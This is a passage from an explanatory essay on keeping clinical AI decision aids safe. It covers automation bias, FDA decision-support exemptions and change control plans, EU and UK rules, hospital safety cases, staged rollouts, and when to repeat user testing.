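Safety depends on the clinician and the model together. The main exception is software that acts alone, such as a system that clears normal scans without a radiologist. The safety of such software depends mostly on the model's own accuracy.

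Developers can test an aid with different groups of users at different sites. Testing at ten hospitals, for example, shows how much the results vary between them, and so roughly what to expect at an eleventh. But adding more hospitals would not show how nurses behave after two years with the aid unless the test lasted that long.

Makers can stop a model from changing, and Healthcare Dive reports that, as of November 2024, the FDA had not authorised any device with an adaptive model. But makers can't stop users from changing how they respond to the model. In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study, radiologists accepted more of the AI's positive findings over time. Patients also change, which may make a model less accurate if nobody updates it.

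Whether anyone can bound the changes depends on the aid. A maker can specify which updates it will make and how accurate each must be. Users' behaviour looks harder to bound, but over-reliance has a worst case, in which every clinician follows every piece of advice. Suppose again that an aid is wrong in 5% of cases and that clinicians working alone would get 75% of those right. Per 1,000 patients, complete reliance would add

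$$1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.75 = 37.5$$

errors, and no amount of misplaced trust could add more. If clinicians alone are also right in 75% of the other 950 cases, complete reliance would correct nearly 240 errors. A hospital that could accept this result, even for the patients whom the aid serves worst, would not need to predict how far its staff will come to trust the aid. It would need to keep checking that the aid was still wrong in no more than 5% of cases.

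The sepsis model in Boston missed more than a third of sepsis cases, so nurses who waited for an alert would often have been late. A hospital can use such a model safely only if nurses keep looking for sepsis themselves, and testing before deployment can't guarantee that they will.

Regulators already approve drugs and devices on incomplete evidence and then watch for harm. *Study* (Hayes, 2025) reports that clinical performance studies were available at clearance for only 505 of 903 FDA-cleared AI devices. Incomplete evidence does not make approval worthless, since most of medicine relies on approvals of this kind.

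The comparison with drugs is partly fair, but it assumes that monitoring after deployment will catch the harm. A tablet's contents stay the same from year to year, and if a patient collapses after taking one, her doctor has reason to suspect it. But when clinicians miss a case of sepsis because the AI tool gave no alert, it looks like any other late diagnosis.

A certificate can show only that one version of an aid was acceptably safe with certain kinds of users in certain conditions. It is weak evidence that the aid will be safe a year later unless someone keeps checking that those conditions still hold. The amount of checking needed depends on how much the aid's safety relies on clinicians catching its errors.

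### Which aids the FDA reviews

Some decision-support software is not a medical device under US law, so its maker can sell it without FDA review. Congress set four criteria for this exemption in 2016, and the FDA revised its interpretation of them in January 2026, in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text. To escape review, software must:

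- not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing
- work from medical information, such as test results, diagnoses and guidelines
- support or provide recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing her judgment
- let her review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them

The four kinds of aid that the patient with the allergy met would fare differently:

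| Aid | Position under the guidance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-allergy warning | Usually exempt | The FDA lists it as an example of exempt software |
| Sepsis alert | Medical device | It gives a specific output for an urgent decision |
| Marks on a mammogram | Medical device | The software analyses a medical image |
| List of possible diagnoses from symptoms and test results | Can be exempt | The decision must not be urgent, and the doctor must be able to review the basis |

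Software that gives only one recommendation does not strictly qualify for the exemption. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements. One of its examples is software that suggests a specific antibiotic for the doctor to consider.

The FDA describes automation bias as over-reliance that can cause errors of omission and commission. It says the bias increases in urgent situations because users lack time to consider other information. The experiments on time pressure do not support so firm a claim. The FDA's policy on urgent software is still sensible, because a nurse with one minute to respond can't check much, whether or not time pressure makes her trust the software more.

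Lawyers disagree about how much the 2026 revision deregulates. According to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, the FDA no longer considers automation bias and urgency when it decides whether software merely supports a clinician's decision, which widens the exemption. But both factors still appear under the criterion on independent review, so urgent tools still fail that criterion. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, a reading that fits the text better. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA made more than minor changes without seeking public comment.

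A bigger problem is that the exemption depends on whether clinicians can check the advice, not on whether they do. The medical students in the prescribing experiment could have checked every drug, but most missed the dangerous ones when the software missed them too. The FDA writes only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". A maker can therefore avoid review because clinicians are supposed to catch errors, even if nobody has tested whether they do.

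Software that writes a diagnosis may also be exempt, while software that marks a scan is always a device, even though the diagnosis is usually harder to check. In the FDA's defence, Congress chose the criteria, and it is much easier to tell whether software analyses images than how hard its output is to check.

### Updates that the FDA authorises in advance

If a decision aid is a medical device, its maker can ask the FDA to authorise future updates along with the original product. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new submission.

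The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes the guidance's recommendations as nonbinding, so they cannot oblige makers to repeat user testing after an update. The previous version, transcribed in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), recommended only that makers consider whether testing on a database is enough, whether users need to interact with the device, and how they may need to address "clinical usability".

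A user test can still become compulsory if the maker puts it in the plan. The FDA expects makers to follow their authorised plans, and a product updated in breach of one would generally be illegal to sell. FDA reviewers can therefore ask for a user test before they authorise a plan, but they do not have to.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples in the 2024 version shows how an updated model could be released without being tested with clinicians. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker retrains the model to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within an agreed margin of the original. It tests the new model, though the example doesn't mention a test with nurses, then updates the labelling, tells users and releases it.

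Suppose that sensitivity falls from 90% to 88%, which is within the margin. Because the alarm is now more credible, nurses also trust its silence more, and they find only 40% of the patients it misses instead of 60%. On one ward, nurses used to ignore 10% of true alarms because so many were false, and they now ignore 2%. On another, they ignored 1% all along. Out of 1,000 patients who become unstable, nurses would miss:

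| | Ward that ignored many alarms | Ward that ignored few |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 40 without an alarm + 90 with one = 130 | 40 + 9 = 49 |
| After the update | 72 without an alarm + 18 with one = 90 | 72 + 9 = 81 |

The same update helps one ward and harms the other, though its test results on stored data would be identical for both. To predict whether the update will help or harm, the maker would have to watch nurses use the new version.

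The plans do limit changes to the model well. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version. If makers compared it only with the previous version, five updates could each pass despite losing 2 points of sensitivity, for a total loss of 10 points.

Few makers have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. So for most aids, the maker has to judge whether each update is significant enough to need a new submission.

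### Generative AI and third-party models

A device maker can't specify changes to the model in advance if another company controls it. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* explains that many generative products rely on a supplier's technology, which may be updated by the supplier after the device is on sale. The maker could pay for a fixed version, but only for as long as the supplier keeps running it.

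In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The discussion paper sets no requirements, and according to RAPS's *GenAI*, it drew more than 500 comments with competing advice.

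The FDA suggests evaluating medical devices that use generative AI somewhat as hospitals evaluate doctors. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the maker would first test the device's clinical knowledge, safety and communication, then confirm that it works in realistic conditions. Depending on the risk, the maker could confirm this by testing the device on past patient data, running it on current patients without using its output in their care, testing it with actors playing patients, or running a full trial.

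Testing a model's general competence, as exams do for doctors, makes sense because nobody can test every possible question. But a supplier can replace the model overnight, so a past test result is less dependable than a doctor's credentials. Competence tests also don't measure how readily clinicians will accept the model's mistakes. Neither does silent running, in which the model runs without clinicians seeing its output.

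Relying more on monitoring is a reasonable trade only if the monitoring can detect the harm. Reports of device failures and figures on how often doctors agree with the AI would not be enough, because neither reliably reveals automation bias.

### The rules in Europe and the UK

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable those people to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Awareness is a weak protection, since the students in Skitka's study made no fewer omission errors after being taught about them. Article 14 sets no limit on how often users may accept wrong advice.

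Most AI decision aids sold in the EU as medical devices would count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, because device law requires an outside body to assess them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since July 2026, moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices. Until then, makers must follow EU device law, which requires them to reduce the risk of use errors. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of its duties would not apply to them directly.

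The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that alters the system's intended purpose, or one that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance with the Act. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that its maker planned and documented for the original assessment do not count. The FDA's plans work in a similar way. If nurses on a ward stopped checking patients who had no alerts, that would not trigger a new assessment either, because the system itself would not have changed.

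In 2024, the UK's medicines and devices regulator (MHRA) opened the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox in which companies, the regulator and the NHS work together on problems with particular AI products. One of the first products, from the company Newton's Tree, monitors how other AI tools perform in hospitals. Taking part doesn't mean a product is approved. The regulator is using the Airlock to find out what evidence it should ask for, so the Airlock doesn't yet provide hospitals with guidance on when to repeat user testing.

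### A safety case for a sepsis score

NHS standards in England require both the maker of health software and the organisation that deploys it to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. A hospital has to write its own safety case because the maker can't know how the hospital's wards work.

For the sepsis score, the main claim might be that patients with sepsis on these wards get treatment at least as quickly with the score as without it, and that staff can manage the extra work. That claim depends on several smaller ones. The limits here are only illustrations:

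| Claim | Evidence before launch | What would undermine it later |
|---|---|---|
| The score flags about 62% of sepsis cases, with about six false alerts for each true one | Silent running on the hospital's own patients | Sensitivity below 55%, or more than ten false alerts for each true one |
| Nurses find patients whom the score misses | Simulated shifts that include missed cases | Longer waits for antibiotics among patients without alerts |
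| Nurses act on true alerts | Simulated shifts with a realistic number of false alerts | Slower responses to alerts |
| Staff notice when the score stops updating | A test in which the laboratory link fails | An outage that nobody reports within an hour |
| Staff have time to check alerts | Timed checks and workload ratings | Late routine observations on days with many alerts |

Testing the model alone would support only the claim about sensitivity and false alerts. The other claims depend on people, and the right-hand column lists something the hospital can monitor for each.

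A safety case can also give false confidence, because the people who write it usually want the project to go ahead and tend to look for evidence that supports it. The hospital could ask someone outside the project to look for missing claims. For example, an agency nurse might point out that she often works nights on wards where nobody has explained the score to her.

### Switching on one ward at a time

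A hospital can limit the damage from a mistaken safety case by introducing the score in stages. After running the score silently for a period, it might switch on alerts in two wards, then add the other wards in random order every few weeks. The wards still waiting provide a comparison over the same dates, so the effects of a busy winter or a new antibiotic policy are less likely to be mistaken for effects of the alerts. The comparison isn't perfect, since nurses who move between wards may bring their habits with them.

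The hospital should decide in advance what would make it stop. Serious problems with the screen or the workload may show up within days, but omission errors take much longer to measure. Suppose that 30% of patients with unflagged sepsis get antibiotics late when nurses can't see the score, and that live alerts raise this to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the hospital would need about 160 such patients in each group. At the Boston rate, it would need about 13,000 stays with the score live and 13,000 without, which together are nearly as many as the three Boston hospitals supplied.

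A single hospital may therefore finish its rollout long before it knows whether the score causes omission errors. It could pool its results with other hospitals that use the same product, or look for earlier signs in how staff work.

### Detecting automation bias in live care

To detect automation bias directly, a hospital needs a record of what clinicians would have decided without the aid. In radiology, the software can withhold its output on a random 5% of scans until the radiologist has recorded her own reading. She then sees the output and can change her reading before she signs the report.

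Experts who don't know either answer would only have to review the scans on which the radiologist's first reading and the software disagreed, because negative consultations can't occur on the others. In a department that reads 20,000 scans a year, with the same accuracy figures as before and only yes-or-no answers, about 275 of the 1,000 sampled scans would need review. In about 38 of those, the radiologist would have been right at first and the software wrong. If the department's radiologists switched to the wrong answer in 15 of these 38, the rate would be about 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 26% to 55%. Combining data from ten such departments could narrow the interval to between 35% and 45%.

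Like any test in which clinicians answer before seeing the software's output, this method probably understates the problem. It also can't show how radiologists treat an unmarked scan when they see that output from the start.

A radiology department could add to the queue old scans on which the software is known to have missed something, and reveal each test as soon as the radiologist files her report. Airports do much the same when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If 30 radiologists each read two test scans a week, the department would have about 3,000 results a year. The radiologists would have to know that such tests happen, which might make them more careful with every scan. That would be good for patients, but the results might then not apply to departments without the tests.

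A ward can't add invented patients to a nurse's real shift, but it can compare its current logs with those from the silent period. If nurses now take fewer unscheduled observations of patients without alerts, they may be relying on the score to decide whom to check, or they may have dropped checks that never helped patients. A fall in checking is therefore a reason to investigate, and a new round of simulated shifts could show whether nurses now miss more patients.

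### When to repeat user testing

A user test remains good evidence for as long as the things that produced its result stay roughly the same. The hospital or the maker should repeat it when one of them changes:

| What has changed | Repeat the user test? |
|---|---|
| The new version makes errors on cases that the old one got right | Yes, with those cases, unless very few patients could be affected |
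| The threshold, the wording, the explanation or the timing of the advice | Yes, even if the model is the same |
| A different profession or a different kind of ward starts to use the aid | Yes, with the new users |
| The mix of patients moves outside the range in the test | Yes, with a realistic number of false alerts and missed cases |
| Staff check less, or patients without alerts wait longer | Yes, and consider hiding the output until the results are in |
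| Nothing that anyone has noticed | Yes, on a small scale at fixed intervals, because trust can grow unnoticed |
| The software runs faster, with the same output at the same point in the work | No |

Makers would put off useful improvements if every model update needed a new user test. They can decide which updates need one by working out the most harm each could cause. The update described earlier raised a model's accuracy from 90% to 93% but introduced errors in 6 of every 100 cases. In a hospital with 10,000 patients a year, 600 would get wrong advice where the old version was right, and clinicians who had learned to trust the model in those cases might accept all of it. The update would easily pass an accuracy test because it also corrects the advice for 900 patients, but the possible harm is large enough to justify a user test before release. If an update introduced errors in only one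 case in 10,000, over-reliance on them could add at most one wrong decision a year at that hospital, and monitoring would probably be enough unless that error could be fatal.

A repeat test can be much smaller than the original if it focuses on what changed. For this update, the maker could give clinicians who already use the old version a set of cases that mixes the new errors with plenty of correct advice. It should not recruit only newcomers, because they have no habits from the old version that the update could disrupt.

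A maker could write the triggers for model and design changes into its change control plan. Once the FDA authorised the plan, the maker could not release a covered update without running the tests the plan required. The hospital would still have to watch for changes in its own staff and patients, because the maker may never hear about them.
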